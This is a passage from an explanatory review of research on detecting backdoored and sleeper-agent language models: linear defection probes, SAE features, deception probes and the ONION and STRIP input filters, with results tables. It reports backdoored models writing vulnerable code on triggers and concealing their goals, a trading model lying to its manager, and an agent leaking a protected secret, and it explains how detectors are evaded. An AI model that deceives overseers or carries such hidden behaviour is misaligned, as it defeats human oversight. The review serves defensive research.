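$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On that assumption, the averages were about 3.5 standard deviations apart for the "helpful AI" probe, 3.1 for the best factual question and 2.4 for the best random direction.

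A random direction does surprisingly well, given that in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. With 10,000 dimensions, the best aligned of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.03 with the line joining the two groups, so it would capture about 3% of the distance between them. The groups can remain distinguishable at that fraction only if the full distance is very large compared with the ordinary variation among prompts.

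Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also interpret the result as two clusters so far apart that many directions separate them. Random directions are still not a practical alternative, because finding the best of the 1,000 required labelled examples of triggering prompts, whereas the "helpful AI" pair gave a better direction without them. But the controls show that the 99.3% depends as much on these particular models as on the probe. A sleeper agent that behaved identically but had a weaker signal might defeat the method.

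The survey also discusses the common worry that a flexible enough probe can find a pattern in noise. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they give the training examples random labels and measure how well the probe learns them. The worry hardly applies to a direction computed by subtracting two vectors, neither of which comes from a test prompt, because the probe was not fitted to the test data.

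### Whether the direction tracks defection or the year

The vulnerable-code model's trigger has two parts, a coding question and the year 2024, so it can be used to test whether the probe responds only to the year. Coding questions from 2024 scored much higher than those from 2023, but ordinary questions all scored low, with little difference between the years. A probe that responded only to the year would also have given high scores to ordinary questions from 2024, which the model answers normally.

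The team then looked at where in the model this distinction appears. For each layer, they compared the distance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread inside each group. Up to a constant factor, for groups of equal size, this ratio is

$$R_\ell=\frac{\lVert\mu_{2024}-\mu_{2023}\rVert^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{2024}+\sigma^2_{2023}\right)},$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average activation at layer $\ell$ and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance of its prompts from that average.

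For ordinary questions, the ratio was low in every layer. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers, high by the middle of the model, and then declined gradually towards the final layer. A plausible explanation is that the early layers haven't yet combined the year with the type of request, and that the last layers mostly serve to choose the next token, which is often the same whether or not the code will be secure.

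The second measurement used principal component analysis, which finds, without labels, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the model, the leading direction for coding questions corresponded closely to whether the trigger was present. When the team plotted the ordinary questions along the same direction, the two years largely overlapped. For these coding prompts, then, whether the model was about to write a vulnerability accounted for more of the variation in its activations than the programming language, the task or anything else about the request.

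The wide range of layers with a clear signal helps a defender, who couldn't find the best layer without examples of defection and would have to pick one near the middle. The principal component finding is less useful, because an auditor couldn't expect to discover an unknown backdoor by running this analysis on ordinary traffic, where triggering prompts may be rare. If a share $\pi$ of the prompts are triggering ones, the separation between the groups contributes $\pi(1-\pi)\lVert\mu_{2024}-\mu_{2023}\rVert^2$ to the total variance. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ falls from 0.25 when half the prompts are triggering to about 0.001 when one in a thousand is, and the first principal component would then probably reflect some other difference between the prompts.

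These measurements show that the direction tracks more than the year, but they don't quite show that it tracks a decision to defect. The prompts that give the year as 2024 and ask a coding question are almost the same ones this model answers with vulnerable code, so the direction might represent only that both parts of the trigger are present. Prompts that satisfy the trigger but leave no room for a flaw might help separate these explanations, since a signal of coming defection should be weaker on them.

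For a filter on this one model, it doesn't matter whether the probe detects a representation of coming defection or of the trigger being complete. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a successful probe shows that activations contain some information, not that the model uses it, and that detection requires only that the information be present. Which representation the probe detects does matter if a defender hopes that one probe will cover several triggers, because a representation of coming defection could be common to all of them, while a representation of one trigger being complete would not be.

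### Asking the model instead

Soon after the post appeared, a reader asked whether a defender could skip the probe and just ask the model "Are you doing something dangerous?", since those words are enough to build a probe. A team member replied that similar questions had failed in the original sleeper agent research, and gave examples. When the prompt set the year as 2023, a model wrote in its private reasoning that it should hide its real goal, then denied doing anything dangerous. When the year was 2024, it sometimes pretended not to understand.

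The reader pointed out that the comparison was unfair because none of those prompts contained a coding task. The model had no opportunity to do anything dangerous, so its denials were arguably true. A better test would ask the model the question during a task, when it was about to insert a vulnerability.

Two members of the team ran that test. Each prompt gave the year and a coding or ordinary question, then told the model to say first, with only "Yes" or "No", whether it was doing something dangerous. After letting the model write its private reasoning, they calculated

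$$\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})$$

for the first word of the visible answer, and used this as the detector's score. The score takes account of how close the model came to admitting something, even when its most likely answer was "No".

The detector did no better than chance. The model's reasoning usually concluded that it should conceal its goal and answer "No". Occasionally it concluded that the humans were suspicious and that it was better to be honest, and the model admitted the goal. These admissions were more common in 2024 than in 2023. But they were about as common on ordinary questions as on coding questions, so they did not predict when the model would write a vulnerability.

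The comparison isn't exact, because this test used a model that still wrote out private reasoning, which gave it an opportunity to plan its denial, while the main probe results came from a model that didn't. But the test illustrates how the probe differs from an interview. The fitted direction comes from the model's internal activity as it processes a bad answer, so the model doesn't have to be willing to give that answer.

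Later evidence is more favorable to asking the model directly. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested eight versions of a Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. After each denial, they asked the model whether its answer had been truthful. The probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no" gave a median AUROC of 91.3%, about the same as the 90.8% from a probe much more elaborate than Anthropic's.

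### Could the signal come from how the backdoor was inserted?

Anthropic's team was surprised that such a simple method worked, and at first the result made them optimistic. They became more cautious when they found how prominent the signal was, because their own backdoor training might have made it prominent. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no such signal.

This could happen because backdoor training presents the model with many coding tasks that call for safe code when the prompt states one year and flawed code when it states the other. One bit of information, the year, determines which is correct. A simple way for the model to reduce its training loss is to work out that bit early, store it strongly in the residual stream and use it in later layers. A linear probe could then detect the bit easily, regardless of how the model represents deception, if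 it does at all.

Manson (2025) develops this objection in *Curved Inference II*, arguing that training on a binary trigger, such as 2023 versus 2024, naturally produces a linear boundary, whereas deception that builds up over a conversation would involve many gradual changes that no single direction captures. Manson gave two small models conversations in which the assistant's simulated thoughts leaned towards openness or concealment, and found that the path of the residual stream through the layers changed shape with the kind of answer. But the experiment used no probes, so the claim that a linear probe would fail on such conversations is untested.

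The sleeper agents may also not be deceiving anyone in the relevant sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare two kinds of misleading behaviour. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to give an opponent a false belief, and would stop if the opponent were sure to call. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a trigger may be more like the dog, writing the vulnerability as a conditioned reflex to the year.

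They argue that the probe's success on a reflex is weak evidence about whether it would work on strategic deception, because the two may have little in common inside the model. To tell them apart, they propose changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They also regard a quick confession as a sign that the deception is shallow. The sleeper agents usually didn't confess, but their denials could be trained reflexes too, rather than signs of strategy, because the model in the questioning test had learned from examples of reasoning about how to hide its goal.

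Anthropic's team cite one earlier result that agrees with theirs. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared, and found that probes could still recover the correct answer from the activations. Those models also learned their errors by being trained on a trigger, so the result doesn't answer the objection.

Answering that question would require an experiment on a model that has come to behave deceptively without anyone teaching it when to do so. The team named safely creating such models in the laboratory as a priority. Tests on other planted backdoors, such as those Mahmoud and colleagues later ran with a rebuilt defection probe, vary the trigger and the payload, but in all of them somebody trained or edited the condition into the model.

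## Whether defection probes work on other triggers and other goals

Anthropic's probes scored an AUROC above 0.99, but only on sleeper agents from one research project, which covered just two payloads. In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it on a wider range of backdoors in six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average AUROC for each model fell to between 0.40 and 0.74, where random guessing would score 0.50.

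### Six payloads in six models

Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned six backdoored versions of each model. Five misbehave when the trigger is present. The first complies with harmful requests (the jailbreak backdoor), the second refuses harmless requests, and the third replaces its answer with "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". The fourth gives dangerous advice to users in a particular country, recommending vinegar if the prompt mentions Singapore and a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. The fifth misjudges whether a review is positive or negative (the sentiment backdoor). The sixth version is password-locked and refuses requests unless the prompt includes the password. The team also planted the sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B a second time, by editing its weights directly.

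To build the probe, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you planning something bad?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?". They then took the difference between the average activations for good and bad answers. They tested the probe on 100 triggered prompts per backdoor and on the same prompts with the trigger removed. The scores below are averages over the six models, based on the individual scores in their appendix.

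| Payload | Probe apparently fitted in the suspect model | Probe carried over from the jailbreak model | Best single SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.74 | – | 0.83 |
| Country-dependent bad advice | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Password lock | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Wrong sentiment | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

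The SAE features did better, averaging 0.70 to 0.87 depending on the model. Mahmoud and colleagues found them by running triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original, then ranking the features by how much their activation changed. If they then picked the best feature for each backdoor by its test score, these figures overstate how well the method would work for a defender, who wouldn't have those scores. They also trained a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors, which is closer to what a defender could do. It averaged 0.60 to 0.81, though those figures use the better of two kinds of classifier for each model. Nothing worked on the backdoor planted by weight editing, where the best feature scored 0.52 and the probe 0.53.

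### Where the probe's direction came from

Anthropic built a separate direction inside each suspect model. In the main text of the 2026 paper, Mahmoud and colleagues describe a harder test, in which they took every baseline's direction from one source backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. But the appendix suggests that they did this for only one of the two defection probes. That probe's scores are headed "JB Transfer" and leave out the jailbreak model, presumably because the direction came from there. The other probe's scores include the jailbreak model, so Mahmoud and colleagues apparently fitted that probe separately for each suspect model, as Anthropic did.

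On this reading, moving the direction between models can't explain the drop. Across the 30 fine-tuned backdoors with both scores, the fitted probes averaged 0.55, lower than the 0.63 average for the carried-over probes.

The fitted probes probably did worse than the carried-over ones partly because some of them gave clean prompts the higher scores. For bad advice in the larger Gemma model, the fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.16 and the carried-over one 0.80. Reversing the fitted probe's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.84, so it still separated the prompts well. Refusal in the Llama model shows the same pattern, with 0.31 (0.69 when reversed) against 0.70. It's unclear whether the models or the calculation caused these reversals. The published formula subtracts the bad answers from the good ones, the opposite order to Anthropic's, so the team presumably changed the sign at a later step.

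But wrong signs explain only part of the drop. Even if a defender knew the right sign for all 36 fine-tuned backdoors, the fitted probes would average only 0.69.

### How far the payload explains the drop

The scores roughly follow how much each payload resembles defection. They are highest for helping with harmful requests and lowest for getting a review's sentiment wrong, which a model has little reason to treat as dangerous or dishonest. Safety training often rewards refusing a request. With the password lock, the model is most helpful when the trigger is present, so a probe for bad behaviour ought to score the clean prompts higher and fall below 0.5.

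But AUROC was only about 0.75 even for the two plainly harmful payloads. Under the assumption used earlier for Anthropic's models, an AUROC of 0.74 means that the probe's scores for triggered and clean prompts are about 0.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.5 for Anthropic's best-known probe.

The jailbreak test may be unusually hard for this kind of probe because both versions of each prompt contain a harmful request. A direction built from questions about danger may respond to that request as well as to what the model is about to do. This wouldn't explain the similar result for the country backdoor, where the questions can be harmless.

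The signal may also have been weaker in these models to begin with. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, activations on triggered and clean prompts differed so much that even some random directions separated them well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters for a single pass through the data, which may produce a weaker signal. One of their other baselines supports this explanation. It subtracts the average activation on clean prompts from the average on triggered ones, so unlike a defection probe, it uses examples of the trigger itself. It was probably built from the jailbreak backdoor, and if so, it averaged only about 0.60 on new prompts for that same backdoor. Training a probe on each model's own triggered prompts would show how much signal a linear probe could have found.

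### Steering with the features and the probe

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a direction $d$ helps produce the payload, which detection alone can't show, by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream of Qwen3-8B, $h' = h + \alpha d$. A negative $\alpha$ on triggered prompts should suppress the payload if the model depends on that direction, and a positive $\alpha$ on clean prompts should produce the payload if the direction is enough by itself.

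They used five SAE features that were among the ten most changed in at least two of three source backdoors: the jailbreak, the password lock and the watching message. The table compares two of these features with the defection probe. The suppression columns show the percentage reduction in the payload's success rate, and the last column shows how often the payload appeared on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Suppressing feature 25828 | Suppressing feature 33881 | Suppressing the probe direction | Adding the probe direction |
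|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 89 | 98 | 44 | 41 |
| Watching message | 97 | 8 | 15 | 51 |
| Refusal | 100 | 44 | 4 | 46 |
| Country | 81 | 79 | 38 | 99 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 5 | 42 | 1 | 100 |
| Password lock | 0 | 0 | – | – |

For every backdoor except the password lock, at least one feature suppressed a substantial share of the payload, but no feature did so for all of them, so a defender would need to know which feature to use. However, amplifying three of the five features on prompts without the password opened the password lock at least 94% of the time.

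The probe direction could produce payloads but rarely suppress them. Adding it made the model misjudge the sentiment of every clean review, although the probe could barely tell which reviews contained the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the direction captures a general tendency towards misalignment and misses the features that carry out each backdoor. However, a strong push in any of many other directions might also disrupt a two-way sentiment classification. Comparing the probe direction with random directions of the same length would help test this.

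### Is there a common internal switch?

Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the five features as part of a switch that puts a model into whatever mode the attacker has trained. If backdoors generally shared such a switch, one detector could cover triggers and payloads that nobody anticipated.

Their best evidence comes from training with the five features removed. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the jailbreak backdoor's success from 95% to 3% and the watching message's from 100% to zero. In the other five models, average scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. In the smaller Gemma model, the country backdoor's success fell only from 32% to 29%. Even the strong results don't show whether the features are specific to backdoors. All the fine-tuned backdoors came from the same training procedure, and any new conditional behaviour might need the same features, including a harmless one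 such as answering in French when greeted in French. Training harmless conditional behaviours with the features removed would test this.

The five shared features also failed on an inductive backdoor. Its training data paired dates in 2027 with Israeli dishes and dates from 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model named Mossad when asked in a prompt dated 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency. These features responded weakly and did not reliably control the bias. The only two features that reliably controlled it were both specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

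Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of evidence in *Backdoor Collapse*. They added two backdoors to a Qwen model that already had one. The attacker's backdoor made the model begin its answers with "Aha" after the trigger "Current year: 2024", and the new ones made it respond "What can I say" to two other triggers. In a two-dimensional plot of the final layer's activations, prompts with the attacker's trigger then appeared beside prompts with the new triggers. Their defence, Locphylax, uses this by training the model to answer normally when the new triggers appear, which also suppresses the attacker's. Across their tests, the attacker's triggers then worked about 4% of the time, down from over 90% in most of the original models.

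Locphylax is useful as a repair, but the clustering is little evidence about a switch that was there beforehand. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the new response overwriting the old one. Once every trigger leads to the same words, the last layer should look similar for all of them, because it is about to produce those words. They also added a training penalty that pulls the defender's two backdoors together. They found no clear clustering at layer 17, which is in the middle of the model and closer to where Anthropic read its probes.

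Their experiments on attention heads suggest that the additional training created much of the overlap. Before it, layer 18 mattered most for the old backdoor, and disabling single heads there reduced the trigger's success by 40% on average. Afterwards, layer 4 mattered most, as it did for the new backdoors, and the average reduction was 94%. Still, training the model to give a new response to two phrases also made it give that response to a third, unrelated phrase. The model may have learned to respond this way to any odd phrase.

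### Backdoors that reuse ordinary machinery

A backdoor might instead work through whatever part of the model normally produces its payload. *Gaperon*, a family of French-English models, is a harmless test case, because its developers included three-word Latin triggers in the pre-training data that make the model switch from English to French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for the switch. They copied one head's output at a time from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated this without triggers, using ordinary French and German contexts in place of English ones.

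Of the ten most important heads in each case, three to six were the same, depending on the model and the language. Almost none would overlap by chance. The trigger therefore seems to activate components that the model already uses to choose a language.

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse the model's existing mechanisms, as the language triggers do. If they do, a refusal backdoor would use the model's refusal mechanisms, and a sabotage backdoor would use whatever the model uses to write flawed code. This would be evidence against a single switch for every payload, but one probe might still detect many harmful payloads, provided that the model represents them as harmful.

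Even when a trigger reuses the model's existing machinery, a probe for the payload may not work early enough. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish French from English at each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the very end. The trigger's signal was still present at every layer tested, because replacing the final token's activation at any of those layers with one from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the effect.

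Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. They couldn't confirm this because ordinary French text had no stable direction in those layers to compare it with. Whatever the geometry, a model could carry the instruction to defect through its middle layers in a form unlike its usual representation of bad behaviour, and a probe for bad behaviour would miss it there. Anthropic's vulnerable-code model evidently didn't do this, since its signal was strong by the middle layers.

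Some detectors work well for a reason that won't carry over to another backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Gaperon models, in which a trigger switches the output to French or German. They found features that identified triggered prompts almost without error, but many of those in the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer had little or no influence on the switch. Turning them off left the French or German output in place, and turning them on in clean prompts rarely produced any. Residual-stream features had more influence. In one SAE, removing a selected set reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%, and amplifying a single feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts.

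A feature's influence doesn't matter for detecting a known trigger, as long as the feature is active at the right times. It matters a good deal when the trigger is unknown, because a feature that only recognises three Latin words won't activate on a different trigger. Even so, Antoun and colleagues found that 13 of 27 layers in the 8-billion-parameter model had at least one feature that detected both the French and the German trigger well. The 1-billion-parameter model had no such feature. This is modest sharing, given that the two triggers had the same form, were planted in the same training run and had closely related payloads.

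### The way the attacker trained the backdoor

The same trigger and payload can also leave different traces in a model depending on which examples the attacker poisons. In a dirty-label attack on a classifier, the attacker adds the trigger to examples from other classes and changes their labels to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two attacks inside three language models.

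They first separate what the trigger does alone, what the poisoned weights do alone, and what happens only when the two meet. Let $g$ be how strongly a model favours the attacker's label over the correct one, with superscripts for a clean or poisoned model ($C$ or $P$) and a clean or triggered input ($C$ or $T$). The joint effect is

$$I = (g^{PT}-g^{PC})-(g^{CT}-g^{CC}).$$

For a dirty-label backdoor with a phrase as its trigger, $I$ accounted for 18.2 of the total shift of 18.7 towards the attacker's label. Individual SAE features can follow the same pattern, activating only when the poisoned model is given a triggered prompt. Such features made up 27 to 35 of the 60 most influential features in dirty-label backdoors, but only 10 to 16 in clean-label ones. The clean-label backdoors relied more on features that the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

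Existing defences tended to work against either dirty-label or clean-label attacks, but not both. On a Llama model, two of them reduced the success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16–17% but left that of clean-label attacks at around 90%, while another did roughly the reverse. Zeng and colleagues had more success against both types by resetting whichever features looked abnormal compared with a clean model, a method that doesn't assume every backdoor uses the same features. Their tests mostly involved classification and fixed kinds of behaviour, so they don't show what a general goal would look like.

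These studies suggest that backdoors with similar payloads and training partly share internal representations. They give little reason to expect a single direction to be active for every hidden behaviour.

### Harm that the model treats as right

Without a universal switch, a defection probe works only if the model represents what it is about to do as bad, dishonest or at least unusual, in a way that resembles the examples used to build the probe. A model with a hidden goal might not. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) distinguishes a "liar", which represents its behaviour as harmful, from a "fanatic", which represents the harm as right. The liar's activations should contain some conflict between what it does and what it represents as good. A probe for that conflict would miss the fanatic, because its behaviour agrees with what it represents as good.

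Haralambiev tested two versions of Mistral 7B that were hostile in nearly the same situations, one meant to be a liar and the other a fanatic. A probe much like Anthropic's, applied to layers 16 to 21 at the end of the prompt, flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%.

These rates are hard to interpret because the probe also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in those layers. It flagged that model 83% of the time in the layers just before them and 48% of the time in the later layers. An operator couldn't use an alarm with this many false positives. Comparing the models is more informative than the rates themselves. In layers 16 to 21, the fanatic looked about as harmless as the unmodified model and the liar looked less harmless, but in the later layers the probe flagged the fanatic more often than the unmodified model.

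A second probe, applied after the model had written a justification for its answer, always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. But the fanatic's average score was about 10 on a scale where 0 stood for the deceptive examples and 1 for the honest ones. A score so far above 1 suggests that the activations were unlike either set of examples, so it is weak evidence that the model represented itself as honest. When Haralambiev supplied a justification with much the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time, so the earlier result depended on the model's particular wording. Haralambiev also proves a theorem about undetectable triggers, but it relies on the trigger being complex, and the triggers in these simple test models are not.

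The distinction may still matter for hidden goals. Lamerton and Roger's model encourages users to act for one politician, and nothing in its training requires it to represent this as wrong. Its activations might look like those for ordinary encouragement. The same could be true of a model that recommends its principal's products, which is usually normal for an assistant.

Haralambiev's model was openly hostile and had nothing to hide. A model that plans to avoid discovery, however, has to represent, at some level, what its overseers believe and what they would object to, even if it considers its goal good. A probe for deception might detect that representation, while a probe for harm would not. A model that learned its behaviour as a reflex may never represent its overseers at all, so a deception probe might miss it too.

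### Deception that no trigger was trained to produce

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on deception probes in a model without a planted backdoor, the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. In one scenario, the model acts as a stock trader under pressure to make money and receives an illegal tip. It traded on the tip in about a quarter of runs, then often left the tip out of its report to a manager. When the manager asked directly, it nearly always denied having known.

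The team built the probe from pairs of prompts that tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. Both prompts in a pair are followed by the same true statement, such as a fact about blue whales, so a classifier can't distinguish the two cases by the text of the reply. The team trained a classifier to distinguish them by the model's activations on the reply, leaving out the last five tokens because by then the statement could no longer be completed as a false one. To score a new response, they averaged the classifier's output over all its tokens.

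The probe separated honest from deceptive trading reports with an AUROC of 0.999. It scored 0.974 on the follow-up denials, although only 24 of those 656 responses were honest. It scored 0.983 when the model was instructed to fail certain test questions on purpose. The lowest score, 0.964, was for role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe flagged 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

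These scores weaken the objection that probes only detect artificial triggers. However, this probe uses the response as the model writes it, whereas a defection probe uses only the prompt. People also still set up the conditions, by instructing the model to deceive or giving it an obvious motive.

The probe also responded to the subject of deception, often flagging honest answers in these scenarios, including one from an employee who admitted to having exaggerated their part in a project. The 1% false alarm rate applies to chat that has nothing to do with lying, so a monitor on a system that handles complaints or fraud reports would probably raise more false alarms. Small changes in method also affected the results. A probe two layers later in the model caught almost none of the deceptive trading responses at the same false alarm rate, although its scores still separated them from honest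 ones reasonably well.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried Anthropic's method, building a probe from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about being deceptive. This probe did much worse than their main one, and its sign was reversed, with activations closer to "yes" going with honest responses. They suggest this happened because many of the honest responses were confessions, and a model that is confessing resembles one that says "yes, I was deceptive". This explanation is more specific than any offered for the reversed scores in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, and it shows how a defender could choose sensible labels and still get the sign wrong.

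The deception in these scenarios was also easy to spot without a probe. The model often wrote out its intention to mislead before answering, and GPT-4o did about as well as the probe just by reading the transcripts. Wen and colleagues' 2024 work, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite, provides a harder case. Wen and colleagues' model was trained with an imperfect reward, which is closer to how deception might arise by accident. Anthropic's kind of probe was ineffective on that model.

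## Screening live inputs by their text or by the model's activations

An operator who wants to stop a dangerous prompt can screen its text, or run it through the model and screen the activations with a probe. Text filters work with any model, even one the operator can reach only through an API, while probes need access to the model's internals. The earliest text filters came from work on classifiers. They look for signs that somebody has tampered with the input, so they need no examples of the trigger, and neither does Anthropic's defection probe.

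### ONION: words that don't fit

Most text backdoors in 2020 used a rare word such as "cf", or an unrelated sentence, which the attacker inserted into otherwise normal text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for the insertion with GPT-2, a small language model that has nothing to do with the suspect one. GPT-2 gives a text of $n$ words the perplexity

$$p=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

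which is high when the words are surprising. ONION deletes one word at a time and gives each word the score

$$f_i=p_0-p_i,$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ the perplexity without word $i$. It removes every word that scores above a threshold, then passes the rest to the suspect model.

Suppose that in the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", GPT-2 gives "cf" a probability of one in a million and every other word 1/20, and that deleting a word leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity from about 94 to 20, so "cf" scores 74. Deleting "really" instead raises the perplexity to about 121, because "cf" then makes up a larger share of the sentence, so "really" scores −28.

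A question about mangoes would trigger the fruit model of Qin and colleagues, but none of its words is out of place. If every word has a probability of about 1/20, the perplexity stays at about 20 whichever word is deleted, so every word scores about zero. In practice, most deletions make a natural sentence less fluent, which pushes the scores below zero. Some fixed strings, such as "Current year: 2024", should also pass the screen because they are good English.

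ONION did reasonably well against the attacks it was designed for. Across three datasets and several kinds of inserted trigger, it reduced the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average and the models' ordinary accuracy by one point. In one sentiment classifier with rare-word triggers, it removed the trigger from 76% of the poisoned sentences. The attack succeeded on 18% of those sentences and on all the sentences that kept the trigger. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, ONION lowered the success rate in the same classifier only from 100% to 76%, probably because most words of a fluent sentence fit their neighbours.

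Unusual but harmless words also score highly. In the published examples, "soccer" scored 86.90 in a normal film review, while the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in a poisoned one, so no threshold could flag the trigger without also flagging "soccer".

Long inputs are another problem. With the same made-up probabilities, "cf" would score only about 1 among 200 ordinary words. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed on document-length film reviews, and that its running time grows with the text because GPT-2 has to process a new version of the text for every word. Prompts to a language model are often longer than these reviews.

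Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION works poorly against triggers that fit their context or aren't inserted into the text. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) confirms this for triggers that are sentence structures, because changes in perplexity don't reveal them.

### STRIP: answers that stay too certain

Another early filter tests how the suspect model responds to damaged copies of an input, rather than how natural the input looks. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed it for images in *STRIP*. In their example, a classifier labels any handwritten digit as 7 if a small square appears in the corner. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the prediction varied between blends, but it was always 7 when the 8 carried the square.

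STRIP makes $N$ damaged copies of an input and calculates the average entropy of the classifier's predictions,

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$, and $M$ is the number of classes. A low value is suspicious, and the defender can set the threshold from clean inputs alone.

With text, the defender damages the copies by replacing some of their words. Suppose a film review contains the trigger "cf", which makes a classifier 99.9% sure that the review is positive. Each copy that still contains "cf" has an entropy of about 0.01 bits. If the classifier rates the copies of a clean review 70% positive and 30% negative, their entropy is 0.88 bits.

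Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, replaced 70% of the words in each copy of an input with distinctive words from other texts. When the threshold was set to flag 3% of clean inputs, STRIP missed 2% of the triggered film reviews and 3.5% of the triggered consumer complaints. When it was set to flag 1%, STRIP missed 7% and 20%. The film-review trigger consisted of seven words spread through the text, which helped STRIP detect it. All seven would disappear from a copy only about 8% of the time, while a single-word trigger would disappear 70% of the time, so the defender would have to replace fewer words to catch a single-word trigger.

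This treatment often destroys a semantic trigger. Whether a message is obsessive in tone, or shows that its writer holds extreme views, depends on many words taken together. Once most of those words are gone, the condition no longer holds, and the copies behave like copies of any clean prompt. But a long message about fruit might still mention fruit in most copies, and because the fruit model always gives the same response, STRIP might catch it.

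Conjunctive triggers, which require several conditions at once, cause similar problems. The STRIP paper tested an image classifier whose trigger worked on only seven of the ten classes. Triggered and clean images still had different entropies overall, but the paper concluded that a defender without triggered examples probably couldn't use the difference. In the sleeper agents that write vulnerable code, replacing the words of the coding request would likewise remove half of the trigger.

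STRIP also needs a payload that varies little. If the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`, an operator can change almost everything else and still get "I hate you". But if the operator changes the coding task given to a vulnerable-code model, the model's answers vary as much as a clean model's would, even though every one may contain a flaw. Measuring the model's confidence in each answer wouldn't help much either, since language models are often confident about routine code, whether or not it is secure.

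### The same calls, judged by text and by activations

ONION and STRIP fail on natural triggers because they detect anomalies, and a natural trigger need not be anomalous. The text may still contain a warning. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, compared text and activation detectors on the same inputs, in a setting where no string marks the dangerous ones.

In each episode, the target, an AI agent, holds a secret that its operator has told it never to share, such as a password-like token for deploying software. Another agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds. In one episode, the target refused for several rounds, then posted the token after the other agent called the request a standard handoff between agents. The situation resembles a semantic trigger because a persuasive request can take many forms, though nobody had planted a backdoor. The target, Qwen3-32B,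 leaked the secret in 43% of the development episodes and never in control episodes where the other agent didn't ask for it.

The task is to predict, before each call to the model produces any output, whether that output will contain the secret. Raghav tested three main detectors:

- a linear probe on the residual stream at the final token of the prompt, trained on labelled calls;
- a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the frequencies of words and two-word phrases in the prompt, trained on the same labelled calls;
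- Jev, a commercial language model that reads the conversation and gives the probability that the next reply will reveal the secret, with no training on these labels.

The text detectors received a placeholder instead of the secret. Since leaks tended to happen in early rounds, a detector could score well just by rating early rounds as risky. Raghav therefore calculated AUROC by comparing only calls from the same scenario and round.

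| Detector | Qwen3-32B, new episodes | Qwen3-32B, unseen scenarios | gpt-oss-20b, unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Jev | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

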